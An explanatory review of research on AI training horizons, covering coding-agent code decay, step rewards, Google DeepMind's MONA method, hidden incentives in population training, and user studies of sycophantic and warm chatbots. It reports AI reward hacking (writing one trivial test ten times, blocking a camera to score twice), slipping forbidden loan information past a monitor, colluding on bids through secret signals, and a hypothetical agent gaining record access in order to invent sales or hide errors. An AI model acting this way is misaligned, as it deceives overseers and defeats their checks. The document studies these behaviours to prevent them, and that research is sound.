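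No agent passed every checkpoint of any problem. A checkpoint counts as passed only if the code also passes all the tests from earlier checkpoints. GPT-5.5 did best of the 15 models by this standard, passing 14.8% of checkpoints. It passed 28.1% when only the new tests were counted. Erosion rose in 77% of runs, and verbosity, the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated, rose in 75.5%. In one run by Claude Opus 4.7, the program's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints.

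Newer models have improved only slightly. On the leaderboard for Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, GPT-6 Astra has the best strict score, 16.3% (32 checkpoints, compared with 29 for GPT-5.5). GPT-5.6 Sol has the best score on new tests alone, 32.1%. GPT-6 Astra's code is half as verbose as GPT-5.5's, but its erosion is slightly higher, at 0.56 compared with 0.49. The leaderboard doesn't include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

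Programs by human developers look healthier on both measures. Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents' code with 473 public Python projects.

| Measure | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share in which erosion rose over time | 77% | 53% |

Erosion also grew about five times as fast per step in the agents' programs as in the established projects, but the steps differ. A checkpoint adds a substantial new feature to a program that is only a few steps old, while a typical change to an established project may fix one fault. The averages are safer evidence than the growth rates, although comparing young programs with mature ones is also imperfect.

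### What makes the next change fail

If erosion makes later changes harder, tidier code should pass more checkpoints. Orlanski and colleagues tested this indirectly by giving three models a list of bad habits to avoid.

| Model | Erosion, without and with the list | Checkpoints passed, without and with the list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64, 0.42 | 11.2%, 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51, 0.28 | 10.7%, 9.2% |
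| GPT-5.5 | 0.49, 0.21 | 14.8%, 9.2% |

The code started out cleaner but mostly still got worse from checkpoint to checkpoint. Only GPT-5.4's code improved over the course of a problem. An instruction to plan before writing had a smaller effect on erosion, and the two kinds of instruction raised costs by 12% on average.

None of the three models passed more checkpoints with the list, and GPT-5.5 passed 11 fewer, so lower erosion brought no visible improvement in correctness over a handful of checkpoints. Lower erosion might still help over years of changes, or help a person who has to read the code. But erosion is a proxy for the later problems caused by a bad design, and this result gives little reason to think it is a good proxy over short runs.

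Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agent Debt Is Broken Behavior, Not Messy Code* (2026), an AI-generated article, summarises two studies, CodeThread and SWE-Maintain, in which agents completed fewer tasks when they built on code by other agents than when they built on code by people. In CodeThread, standard measures of maintainability did not explain the difference. In SWE-Maintain, two-thirds of the agent-written starting points already failed tests for features that should have been working. Where the inherited code passed those tests, the disadvantage was indistinguishable from zero. If the summary is accurate, the later disadvantage comes mainly from bugs that nobody caught at the time, and running all the old tests after each change would catch many of them.

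Agents also fail to reuse their own good work. Snorkel AI describes a problem in which the agent writes a calculation at the first checkpoint and is explicitly told to reuse it at the fifth. Models often rewrite it from scratch instead and get it wrong.

*Reading the SlopCodeBench Paper* (2026), a blog post, objects that the benchmark withholds context that a developer would normally have. It argues that code decays because each checkpoint starts without the earlier conversation, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary work with AI assistants. The objection has some merit. An agent told only about Python can't be blamed for not foreseeing other languages, and it may be sensible to write a simple tool for Python, since preparing for languages that never arrive would be a waste. Missing context is a weaker excuse for letting one function grow to 240 lines, because the agent can read that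 function before adding to it.

### Before and after AI tools became common

Evidence from real projects is harder to interpret. Orlanski and colleagues compared 321 of the human projects before and after January 2024, about when AI help with programming became common. Each had enough changes in both periods. The typical project's erosion rose by 0.014 and its verbosity by 0.002. About 59% of the projects were more eroded in the later period.

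This is weak evidence that AI tools are making code slightly worse, because the researchers split the projects by date and did not know which had adopted AI tools. Projects also tend to become more complex with age, and erosion rose in 53% of the human histories. A better study would compare projects that adopted a tool with similar ones that did not, before and after the adoption date. Even then, teams might adopt a tool just as they start to expand quickly, which could raise erosion without any effect from the tool.

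### Rewards for finished work and for progress

Training could explain part of the agents' behaviour. METR's *Research Update* (2025) points out that developers like automatic scores, such as whether code passes a set of tests, because they are quick and reusable. Such scores miss qualities like good documentation, and models may improve less at these than at what the scores measure. Training of this kind would not have rewarded an agent for making its code easy for the next person to change.

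If an agent writes unclear code because its reward ignores later effects, one fix is to lengthen the reward's horizon. Alternatively, a reviewer could score the code's clarity on the day the agent writes it.

Rewarding only the final result of a long task brings back the credit-assignment problem. *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that common training methods give every action in an attempt the same credit, and the resulting noise grows with the number of steps. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,547 papers and found that researchers increasingly respond by scoring individual steps, as the onion training did.

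Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, designed step rewards that add up to progress on the whole problem. Suppose a problem has 24 parts and a model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 17 million attempts, so a reward for complete solutions will almost never arrive. Progressive point matching instead takes a reference solution, lists its intermediate results, and rewards each stretch of the model's reasoning by

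φ(after the stretch) − φ(before it),

where φ is the number of listed results the model has reached. This resembles the shaping formula with γ = 1, and the terms cancel in the same way, but a failed attempt keeps its partial credit at the end. To stop partial credit from beating a solution, Fu and colleagues count every listed result as reached once the model gets the final answer. A model that finds a shorter route than the reference solution therefore loses nothing.

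Under partial credit, the best policies are provably the same as under a reward for the final answer alone, provided that some policy can reach the answer every time. Partial credit can mislead when no policy can. For example, if a problem has ten listed results worth one point each, a cautious policy that always reaches six of them earns 6 points. A risky policy that solves the problem half the time and otherwise reaches none of the results earns 5 on average, although it is the only one of the two that ever solves the problem.

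This method raised the success rate on artificial 16-step mathematics problems to 41.5%, compared with 8.4% from rewarding final answers. On eight-step problems it did slightly worse than rewarding final answers (65.2% compared with 68.4%), probably because complete solutions were already common enough to learn from.

In a further experiment, Fu and colleagues chose problems that a small model had failed to solve in 16 attempts. They trained one copy of the model with a limit of about 4,000 tokens per attempt and another with about 8,000, then tested both with about 16,000. Surprisingly, the copy trained with the shorter limit did better. The other had learned to guess an answer and stop early. Fu and colleagues suggest that 8,000 tokens were just enough for an occasional solution, which encouraged the model to hurry. With 4,000 it could not finish, so it could earn reward only by reaching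 useful intermediate results.

This is not evidence for rewarding immediate gains, because the limit restricted how much the model could write, and in both cases the reward covered progress over the whole attempt, judged against a solution known to work. Fu and colleagues expect that a much longer limit would also remove the pressure to guess, since the model would have room to finish, but they did not test one on these problems.

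## Training with a deliberately short horizon to prevent reward hacking

The agents that ran the simulated wholesaler might have done better if their training had rewarded them for results that came weeks later. But rewarding an agent for distant results also gives it a reason to influence whatever produces those results, including the records and tests people use to judge it.

Suppose the wholesaler's agent earns its reward from the sales on record at the end of the quarter. On day 10 it asks for permission to correct typing errors in the sales records, a request that a supervisor reviewing it that day would probably find sensible. On day 80 it uses that permission to invent sales. Training on the end-of-quarter figures gives the agent a reason to make the request, because the permission makes the later fraud possible. Asking earns nothing on day 10, so training on same-day reward gives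 it no reason to ask.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines multi-step reward hacking as a scheme that needs at least two steps, none of which would earn a high reward alone. In single-step reward hacking, one bad action is enough, as when a chatbot flatters a user. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing the bad behaviour and changing the reward, which fails if nobody notices. The researchers, who worked at Google DeepMind, wanted a method that would help even then. In a blog post on the work, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe the aim as agents "whose long-term plans follow strategies that humans can predict".

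### How MONA works

Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA) trains an AI system to maximise only the reward for its present step. That reward includes an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later.

| Training method | What the agent learns to maximise when it acts |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … |
| Purely myopic | r₁ |
| MONA | r₁ + A |

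Here r₁ is the present reward and A is the overseer's approval. The overseer can be a person, a reward model or a research team, but must judge each action before seeing what it leads to. In ordinary training, an agent learns by trial and error which early actions increase later reward, even if no human understands why. With MONA, the agent learns to take an action for its later benefits only if the overseer expects those benefits.

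Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy if approval equals the future reward that the best policy would earn. If approval instead equals what a human expert would earn by taking over after the current step, the agent earns at least as much as the expert.

The machine that wears out shows how an agent can learn a better policy than its overseer's. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the overseer maintains a good machine but never repairs a worn one. Under this policy, a good machine is worth 80 and a worn one 40. Repairing a worn machine then earns the agent 1 now plus 0.9 × 80 = 72 in approval, a total of 73, while harvesting it earns 4 + 0.9 × 40 = 40. The agent therefore learns to repair worn machines.

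### What the agent has reason to control

To analyse the agent's incentives, Farquhar and colleagues draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The agent's action leads to a new state, which leads to later states, and each state produces a reward. The agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its present action, through that thing, to a reward used to evaluate that action.

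In ordinary training, such paths run through every later state and reward. The researchers prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval. The wholesaler's agent therefore has no incentive on day 10 to control the records on day 80, because they are not on a path to any reward that counts.

The agent can still gain by influencing the approval, for instance by persuading the overseer that a harmful request is useful. The theorem also covers only the incentives this training creates. A model may have picked up other goals earlier, or may complete the first half of a hack by accident. If the overseer approves the request to correct typing errors for honest reasons, the agent will have access to the records on day 80. If inventing a sale then brought an immediate reward, MONA would reinforce it like any other single-step hack.

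### An agent that writes its own tests

In the main programming experiment, the agent, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, solved each problem in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with the output a correct program should give, and then wrote the program.

A fixed copy of the same model scored the tests. Each test earned 1 if its input was valid and its output correct, or 0.3 if only one of these was true. This score did not depend on whether the tests covered the whole problem. The program's score was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 for each character of code. The test score had a tenth of the weight of the program score.

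Farquhar and colleagues used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and ran each training method ten times. They told the model to act as a bad programmer because it otherwise solved such problems so well that training had little to improve. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards, but only ordinary training gave the test-writing step credit for the program's later score.

After 300 to 400 training steps, the agents trained with each method were writing better programs, but their tests had begun to differ. One problem was to write a program that capitalises the first and last letters of every word. The agent from ordinary training tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences.

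By about 500 steps, the agent from ordinary training was clearly hacking its reward. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Because that list was already in order, its program could return it unchanged and still pass every test. Leaving out the sorting command shortened the program by eight characters, which added 0.016 to the agent's reward. The MONA agent's program for the same problem sorted the list. Later in training, the ordinary agent settled on repeating one test and writing a program that always returned the same answer.

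Ordinary training earned more reward than MONA but produced programs that did worse on separate, high-quality tests. Agents tried multi-step hacks under both methods, so MONA's success was not simply due to its agents never encountering one.

MONA removed the extra reward for easy tests but did not reward thorough ones. Because easy tests are simpler to get right, a MONA agent might still drift towards them in a longer run. The agent could also still hack the reward in a single step by writing a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer.

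Here, a developer who saw ten identical tests could start scoring the tests on coverage. The experiment is meant to represent harder cases, in which the overseer cannot tell that the tests are poor. It is good evidence that passing later rewards back to earlier steps can cause reward hacking, since nothing else differed between the two methods. It is much weaker evidence about how often this happens, because the researchers built the task to make a hack available.

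Farquhar and colleagues also built an auction game in which the expected reward hack did not last. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and both could have gained by taking turns to win at very low prices. The agents tried this during ordinary training, sometimes using a tiny opening bid as a secret signal, but went back to competing. The researchers blame the complicated training set-up and treat the result as inconclusive.

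### Blocking the camera

The researchers varied the horizon in a simple game where an agent moves around a four-by-four grid containing two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each move, and a game lasts at most 50 moves. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera monitors the hole and ends the game when it detects a box going in.

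If the agent first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can score with both boxes. The reward for the second box equals the penalty for 100 moves, so the penalty for extra moves can never outweigh it in a 50-move game.

Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval from a policy that plays as intended. With a one-step horizon (MONA), the agent pushed in one box and stopped. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera. Retraining with MONA also corrected an agent that already blocked the camera every time, and took about as many steps as training a new agent.

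Adding random errors to the approval made the agent worse at the task unless it had a longer horizon. Even with large errors, some intermediate horizon gave good results without reward hacking. With no approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon to do the task, though it hacked less than an agent with very inaccurate approval.

Choosing that intermediate horizon would be difficult in practice, because a developer who doesn't know what the hack will be can't tell how many steps it would take. In another version of the game, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera, and the longest safe horizon grew with the number of boxes.

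A slightly longer horizon can lower the total reward. Suppose one route gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100 over three steps, while another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent with a one-step horizon chooses the first route and gets a total of 91. An agent with a two-step horizon chooses the second, because 9 is more than −9, and gets a total of −91. Farquhar and colleagues give an example with the same totals to show why no simple rule connects the length of the horizon to performance or safety.

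### When approval depends on results

In a third experiment, ordinary training taught a model to slip forbidden information about loan applicants past a monitor, but MONA did not. The researchers then replaced the original approval for each first step with the result a frozen copy of the model got by finishing the task from there.

Reward hacking returned, even though the agent still optimised one step at a time. The agent learned to word its first step so that the frozen copy acted on the forbidden information. It could influence the copy and gained from the result, although the copy wasn't deliberately cooperating.

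Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank ways of deciding on approval, roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Forecasts whether the action would help the overseer finish the task | Rules out plans that the overseer could not carry out |
| Forecasts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Rules out plans whose value the overseer cannot see |
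| Asks a better forecaster, such as a market where traders bet on the result | The forecaster may foresee a successful hack and so recommend it |
| Finishes the task and observes the result | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulation | Allows any hack that works in the simulation |
| Lets the agent finish the task for real | Recreates ordinary training |

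They expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases, and used it in their main experiments. The weakness of the betting market is that traders who want to predict the agent's score accurately have no reason to care whether the agent earns it honestly.

### What a short horizon costs

A MONA agent will not learn a good strategy if its overseer can't see that the strategy is good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have had great difficulty producing that move. Go has an exact definition of winning, so an incomprehensible plan posed little risk. When the reward is only a proxy, a surprising plan with a high score may be brilliant or a hack, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

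The onion training at the simulated wholesaler was effectively myopic training with bad approval, and it shows how costly a poor forecast can be.

MONA also can't prevent sycophancy within a single answer, because flattery earns reward immediately. Dividing the work into smaller steps can turn some single-step hacks into multi-step ones that MONA can prevent. But each step must be small enough for the overseer to judge and too small to do serious harm, and nobody knows how small that would be for a very capable agent.

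In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct. They made an exception for safety rules that a developer can't allow an agent to break even occasionally. Training an agent against an imperfect monitor can teach it to avoid detection, because only the violations that the monitor catches are penalised.

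### A follow-up with learned approval

The approval in the grid game came from an exact calculation of the intended strategy, which no real overseer has. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced it with approval from two small models. One predicted the probability that a move was part of intended play, and the other predicted the probability that it was part of a hack. The agent's reward was the difference between the two probabilities.

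| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The figures for ordinary training and exact approval come from data that the original researchers released. They confirm the published contrast, but Heath did not repeat that training in full. The learned-approval figures come from new runs of 768 to 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. Most settings had only one run.

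The best agent with learned approval never reward hacked, but this means little because it failed at the task most of the time. An agent that rarely gets one box into the hole has few chances to score with two. Heath acknowledges this, and adds that with longer training the agent might perform better or start reward hacking again. The result leaves open whether a realistic overseer can give approval that is accurate enough to be useful.

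### Short training with longer selection

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives a different reason for caution. Its experiments studied learners that can improve their scores by changing the inputs they will receive later. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks better by modelling its readers' tastes more accurately or by making those tastes more predictable. Training on immediate accuracy may keep the recommender from learning the second method, because the benefit arrives later.

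One experiment tested whether such incentives stay hidden. In it, a learner plays a game against its own previous choice, either cooperating or defecting at each step.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the immediate reward by 0.5, but cooperating raises the next reward by 1. A learner with γ = 0 should therefore defect every time and receive −0.5 per step, even though constant cooperation would yield 0. Cooperation is a warning sign in this test because it means a supposedly myopic learner is giving up immediate reward for future reward.

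Simple myopic learners almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to keep cooperating scored better, so the selection process copied them. Cooperation often took over in large populations, even though each learner still trained only on its present reward. More frequent copying also made cooperation more likely.

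Q-learning, a common learning method, sometimes failed to act myopically even without any outer selection. In three of five runs with γ = 0, the learner kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Q-learning estimates the value of each choice by averaging the rewards that follow it. If each choice came equally often after cooperation and after defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But a learner usually repeats its last choice, so defecting mostly earns −0.5 and cooperating mostly earns 0. The resulting bias in the averages can lead the learner to act as if future rewards counted.

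As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between several copies of the game, so that each learner's investment benefited whichever learner arrived next. This "context swapping" lowered cooperation to near the level seen without outer selection, though cooperation still reached 20% in some small populations with frequent copying.

Swapping did not work well in a simulated news service. In the simulation, showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw used the service less. Population-based training, which selects the most accurate recommenders, improved predictions but also changed readers' interests faster and further. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those trained this way changed their readers more than equally accurate ones trained without it. The simulation assumed that recommendations change readers,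 so it can't measure how strong this effect is on a real site.

Similar selection can happen outside the training program. A company may train its recommender only on immediate clicks, then test several versions for two months and keep the one with the most returning users. This can select a version that changes users' habits, even though training never rewarded that. Choosing among a few versions is much weaker selection than repeatedly copying the best of a large population, and it is uncertain whether it would have a noticeable effect. But a company that relies on MONA for safety would also need to monitor how it chooses between finished models.

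### The argument over myopic training

In 2020 the researcher Richard Ngo questioned the value of myopic optimisation, and Farquhar and colleagues cite the concern that a model may learn to pursue distant goals of its own. Critics also object to the burden on the overseer. When an agent emails a customer, a developer using ordinary training can wait for the reply before giving any reward, but in myopic training someone has to decide immediately whether the email was good. For difficult work, an overseer might need to be more capable than the agent to judge every step in advance.

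Supporters reply that when results take decades, somebody must forecast them anyway, and they would rather rely on the overseer's forecast than the agent's. They also hope to keep the overseer more capable than the agent, for example by having a person work with several AI assistants.

Another objection is mathematical. For any set of approval scores M, a developer can construct ordinary rewards that lead to the same best policy:

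R = M(this action) − γ × M(best next action).

For the machine that wears out, with γ = 0.9, ideal approval gives a score of 80 for maintaining a good machine and 73 for repairing a worn one. The formula turns the score for maintaining back into the original payment of 8, since 80 − 0.9 × 80 = 8. An agent must work out the same long-term consequences to do well under either method. Supporters largely accept this, but argue that myopic training changes which plans earn reward.

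The programming experiment helps explain why the mathematical equivalence doesn't make MONA pointless. To convert MONA's scores into equivalent ordinary rewards, the researchers would have had to take the score for the tests and subtract the best score a program could then get on them. Easy tests would have brought a larger deduction, cancelling the benefit of writing them. Developers don't normally make that deduction, and without it the two methods gave very different results.

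The hardest objection to answer concerns manipulation. An agent might write a novel one paragraph at a time and plan to include persuasive propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to imagine the rest of the book. An overseer who imagines it in detail may be swayed by the propaganda and approve the opening, but one who can't may be unable to recognise a good opening. Building a rocket can require even more exact forecasts, because the overseer must know months ahead which bolts will matter.

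Supporters of training on approval argue that mistakes in approval tend to be less dangerous than mistakes in reward. In one case, an AI playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points. A person judging each move would probably not have approved another circle. Critics reply that the same person could have given the circling boat a low reward. The disagreement is partly about whether people can judge actions directly, by habit and principle, or only by imagining their results. If they can judge only by imagining results, their approval depends on a forecast, which leaves out useful information from the actual results and may still allow manipulation.

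A compromise is to wait for the results and then score each action separately. This makes the overseer's job easier, but if a series of actions has fooled the overseer by the end, every action in it gets a high score. The loan experiment is evidence that this can happen.

### Pressure to lengthen the horizon

Developers who start with short-term rewards may not keep them. One argument that AI safety researchers have debated online starts with a company that rewards a coding agent for results in the first hour after each release. The company measures these by running the code, monitoring the servers and reading users' complaints. The agent could raise its reward by writing better code, or by hiding errors and deleting complaints.

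Weeks later, the company notices that customers have left and discovers the deception. To fix this, it could mark those releases as failures and train the agent on them. The agent may learn to stop tampering, or to tamper only in ways that the company won't discover within weeks. Each such correction extends the period over which the agent benefits from hiding its behaviour.

Selection could have the same effect without any new training. If most agents cheat for short-term reward, but a few behave well for now because they have longer-term goals, a company that discards the cheaters will be left with the agents that have longer-term goals. Outer selection favoured cooperation in a similar way in Krueger and colleagues' game.

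Sceptics reply that such deception also hurts companies, which gives them strong reasons to fix its cause, as they do with dishonest accounting. That seems right when the damage is visible and falls on the company, but it is less convincing when the damage falls on other people or when removing the visible symptoms is much cheaper than finding the cause. The argument describes a plausible sequence of events but includes no measurement of how often agents would learn the second lesson.

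Carlsmith, who writes about AI systems that might scheme against their developers, distinguishes training a model on long episodes from using short episodes to train it to optimise over long periods. Carlsmith thinks that both the length of the episodes and deliberately teaching long-term tasks affect how likely a model is to acquire goals that extend beyond its training. A MONA agent has short episodes but may still learn to do long-term work from its overseer's forecasts, so the short horizon alone does not determine its goals.

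### Choosing between forecasts and hindsight

MONA rewards an action without using its real consequences, while hindsight feedback shows the rater real or simulated ones. Hindsight feedback is better when the outcome would reveal something the rater doesn't know and the AI system can't fake that outcome. For example, a shopper who believes a chatbot's false claim about a television will learn that it was false after buying the television. MONA would not help if it relied on the shopper's forecast, because the chatbot would already have distorted that forecast within a single conversation.

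MONA is more suitable when an agent can influence the evidence of its own success and an overseer can judge its steps beforehand. A rater who sees that a program passed every test can still be misled if the agent made the tests easy. Farquhar and colleagues regard the loan experiment as an example of hindsight feedback going wrong. They think it is safer to use forecasts for future systems that are far more capable than people, and to deal with single-step hacks by other means.

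The loan result doesn't undermine the television experiment, because Liang and colleagues kept the chatbot's claims from changing what the simulated buyer discovered about the product. In the loan experiment, the frozen copy had to act on the agent's words. Judging in hindsight becomes riskier as more of the simulated future depends on what the agent wrote or did.

One agent may need both kinds of reward. The wholesaler's owner could reasonably use later results to score how much stock the agent buys, provided the agent can't alter the stock count. But the owner should judge a request for access to the sales records when the agent makes it, and shouldn't increase the agent's reward if sales figures later rise.

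## Follow-up studies of people who use AI assistants

A company that offers a chatbot can't check how it affects users' lives as easily as the wholesaler's owner can count the stock to check whether an agent bought well. It sees their ratings and whether they return, but someone who got bad advice about a marriage may rate the chatbot highly and keep coming back. Researchers have therefore begun to follow users for weeks or months, and in one trial for two school years, to see whether the answers people like at the time also leave them better off.

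### Advice that people followed

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had a representative UK sample of 2,302 people each talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked about hobbies.

Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice. The hobby group had also received suggestions, and 59.5% said they had followed them. Even when the advice was hard to reverse or could have serious consequences, more than 60% of people reported following it. They may still have weighed the reasons for the advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted an AI system's moral advice when the system justified it badly.

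People who followed the advice rated its value about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who didn't, but the difference was just as large for advice about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower on well-being than those who had discussed hobbies, but by the follow-up the two groups were indistinguishable.

Talking about a problem felt worse than talking about a hobby, but the difference later disappeared. This differs from an early gain followed by a later loss. A developer who rewarded the model for users' mood at the end of a conversation would have favoured hobbies over problems, with no lasting benefit.

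The result is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. Every participant talked to an AI, so the trial can't show whether they would have been better off talking to a friend or to nobody. One 20-minute conversation is also unlikely to change a measure of general well-being. A person might get useful advice about a job application and feel no different three weeks later.

### Agreement after an argument

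Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested sycophancy more directly in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first compared 11 AI models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. They also selected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all by writers the forum had condemned. The models sided with these writers 51% of the time.

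They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being in a conflict that forum users had blamed on the person who posted about it, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how the approving replies changed people's views, compared with the disapproving ones.

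| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying how human the reply sounded | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, varying whether people thought a human wrote the reply | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Participants nevertheless rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live conversations, they also said they were 13% more likely to return to the chatbot with a similar question. Training on those ratings would push a model towards approval, although approval left people less willing to apologise. Knowing that an AI had written the reply did not protect people from this effect, even though they trusted the reply less than when it was attributed to a human.

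The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment. Nobody could check who had been at fault in that experiment, so some people may have been right not to apologise. Cheng and colleagues also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because people tended to take neutral replies as approval. The difference between the groups therefore combines the effects of flattery and criticism. "Dependence" in this study means trust and an intention to return, which the researchers measured straight after a single session.

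### Three weeks of being agreed with

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, addressed both the short duration and the missing comparison. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one that offered several viewpoints, a challenging one that argued back, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

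People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt better after their conversations and found them more helpful than people who used the neutral one did. But by the end of the study, they were less satisfied with their dealings with other people, scoring 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Their preference for taking problems to friends and family rather than an AI was also 0.37 points weaker than the neutral group's.

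Of the trials with human users, this one comes closest to showing an immediate benefit and a later drawback. The drawback is small, though, and the researchers preregistered social satisfaction only as an exploratory measure. The sycophantic group spent as much time with other people, and felt as well understood by them, as the neutral group did. Their friends may have seemed less satisfying only by contrast with a chatbot that always agreed. If so, the effect might disappear soon after someone stops using the chatbot, but the trial did not follow people long enough to find out.

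In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with a neutral chatbot did. This doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues' results, because the two teams asked different questions. But much of the difference in Cheng and colleagues' experiments may have come from the disapproving replies, which encouraged people to apologise.

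Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three kinds of chatbot, unlabelled, and choose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging one more often said it gave the most objective advice.

### A month with a friendly chatbot

Chatbots can also please people by acting like a friend. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied this behaviour with a steering vector, a pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. The model's behaviour ranged from cold and formal to joking, claiming to have feelings and confiding in the user.

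The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the two warmer versions with the two colder ones on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Difference for warmer versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was, first session | 11 points higher |
| How engaging the model was, twentieth session | 4 points higher |
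| How helpful it was, over the month | No detectable difference |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | 6 points higher |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 6 points higher |

Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term ratings overestimate how much people will like a warm chatbot in the long run. The figures support this, since the warmer versions' advantage was almost three times as large in the first session as in the last. But people still found the warmer versions more engaging after a month. If the gap had kept shrinking at the same speed, it would have closed after about 11 more sessions. It could equally have levelled off, as people's reactions to advertising did on Google and Pandora.

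Meanwhile, people grew more attached to the model. Over the month they became sadder about their conversations ending, especially with the warmer versions, even though they felt less connected to the model and less understood by it. Much of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. Sadness at losing something is not harmful in itself, since people also miss good friends, but Kirk and colleagues are concerned because this attachment came without the usual benefits of friendship.

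The warmer versions had no detectable effect on loneliness and social connection or on emotional health, a score that combined measures of depression, anxiety and general well-being. The estimated effect on emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05 either way, so a large average benefit or harm is unlikely. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who discussed politics. A comparison with people who had only one conversation suggests that the political discussions helped slightly and the emotional ones had no effect, but that comparison was not randomised.

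A few people can be harmed even when the average effect is zero. Kirk and colleagues looked for users who liked the model less over time but became sadder to leave it, and found this pattern in 23% of participants. The warmer versions produced one extra case for every 23 people, or about four in a hundred. Most people who showed this pattern would therefore probably have shown it with a colder model too. Emotional conversations with a warm model produced one extra case for every 11 people compared with political conversations with a cold model.

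Enjoyment and attachment both peaked at a moderate level of warmth, and the warmest version put people off. On the researchers' warmth scale, 0 was the unmodified model and the peak was at 0.5. The typical leading model released in 2025 scored 0.28, so a company that made its chatbot slightly warmer with each update could see both ratings and attachment rise for some time.

### Practice with AI and exams without it

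Learning is easier to measure than well-being, because a teacher can take the chatbot away and set an exam. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) did this with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial ran in about 50 mathematics classes in the autumn of 2023, and its four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the term's curriculum.

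Each session had two parts, according to *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a working-paper version of the study. Pupils first solved practice problems with their notes and textbook. Some also had a chatbot based on GPT-4 that worked much like ChatGPT, and others had a tutoring version that the researchers had designed with teachers' help. All of them then took an exam with no help at all. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports these results, compared with pupils who had no AI:

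| Help during practice | Practice problems solved correctly | Score in the exam |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Tutoring version, which gave hints but not answers | 127% more | About the same |

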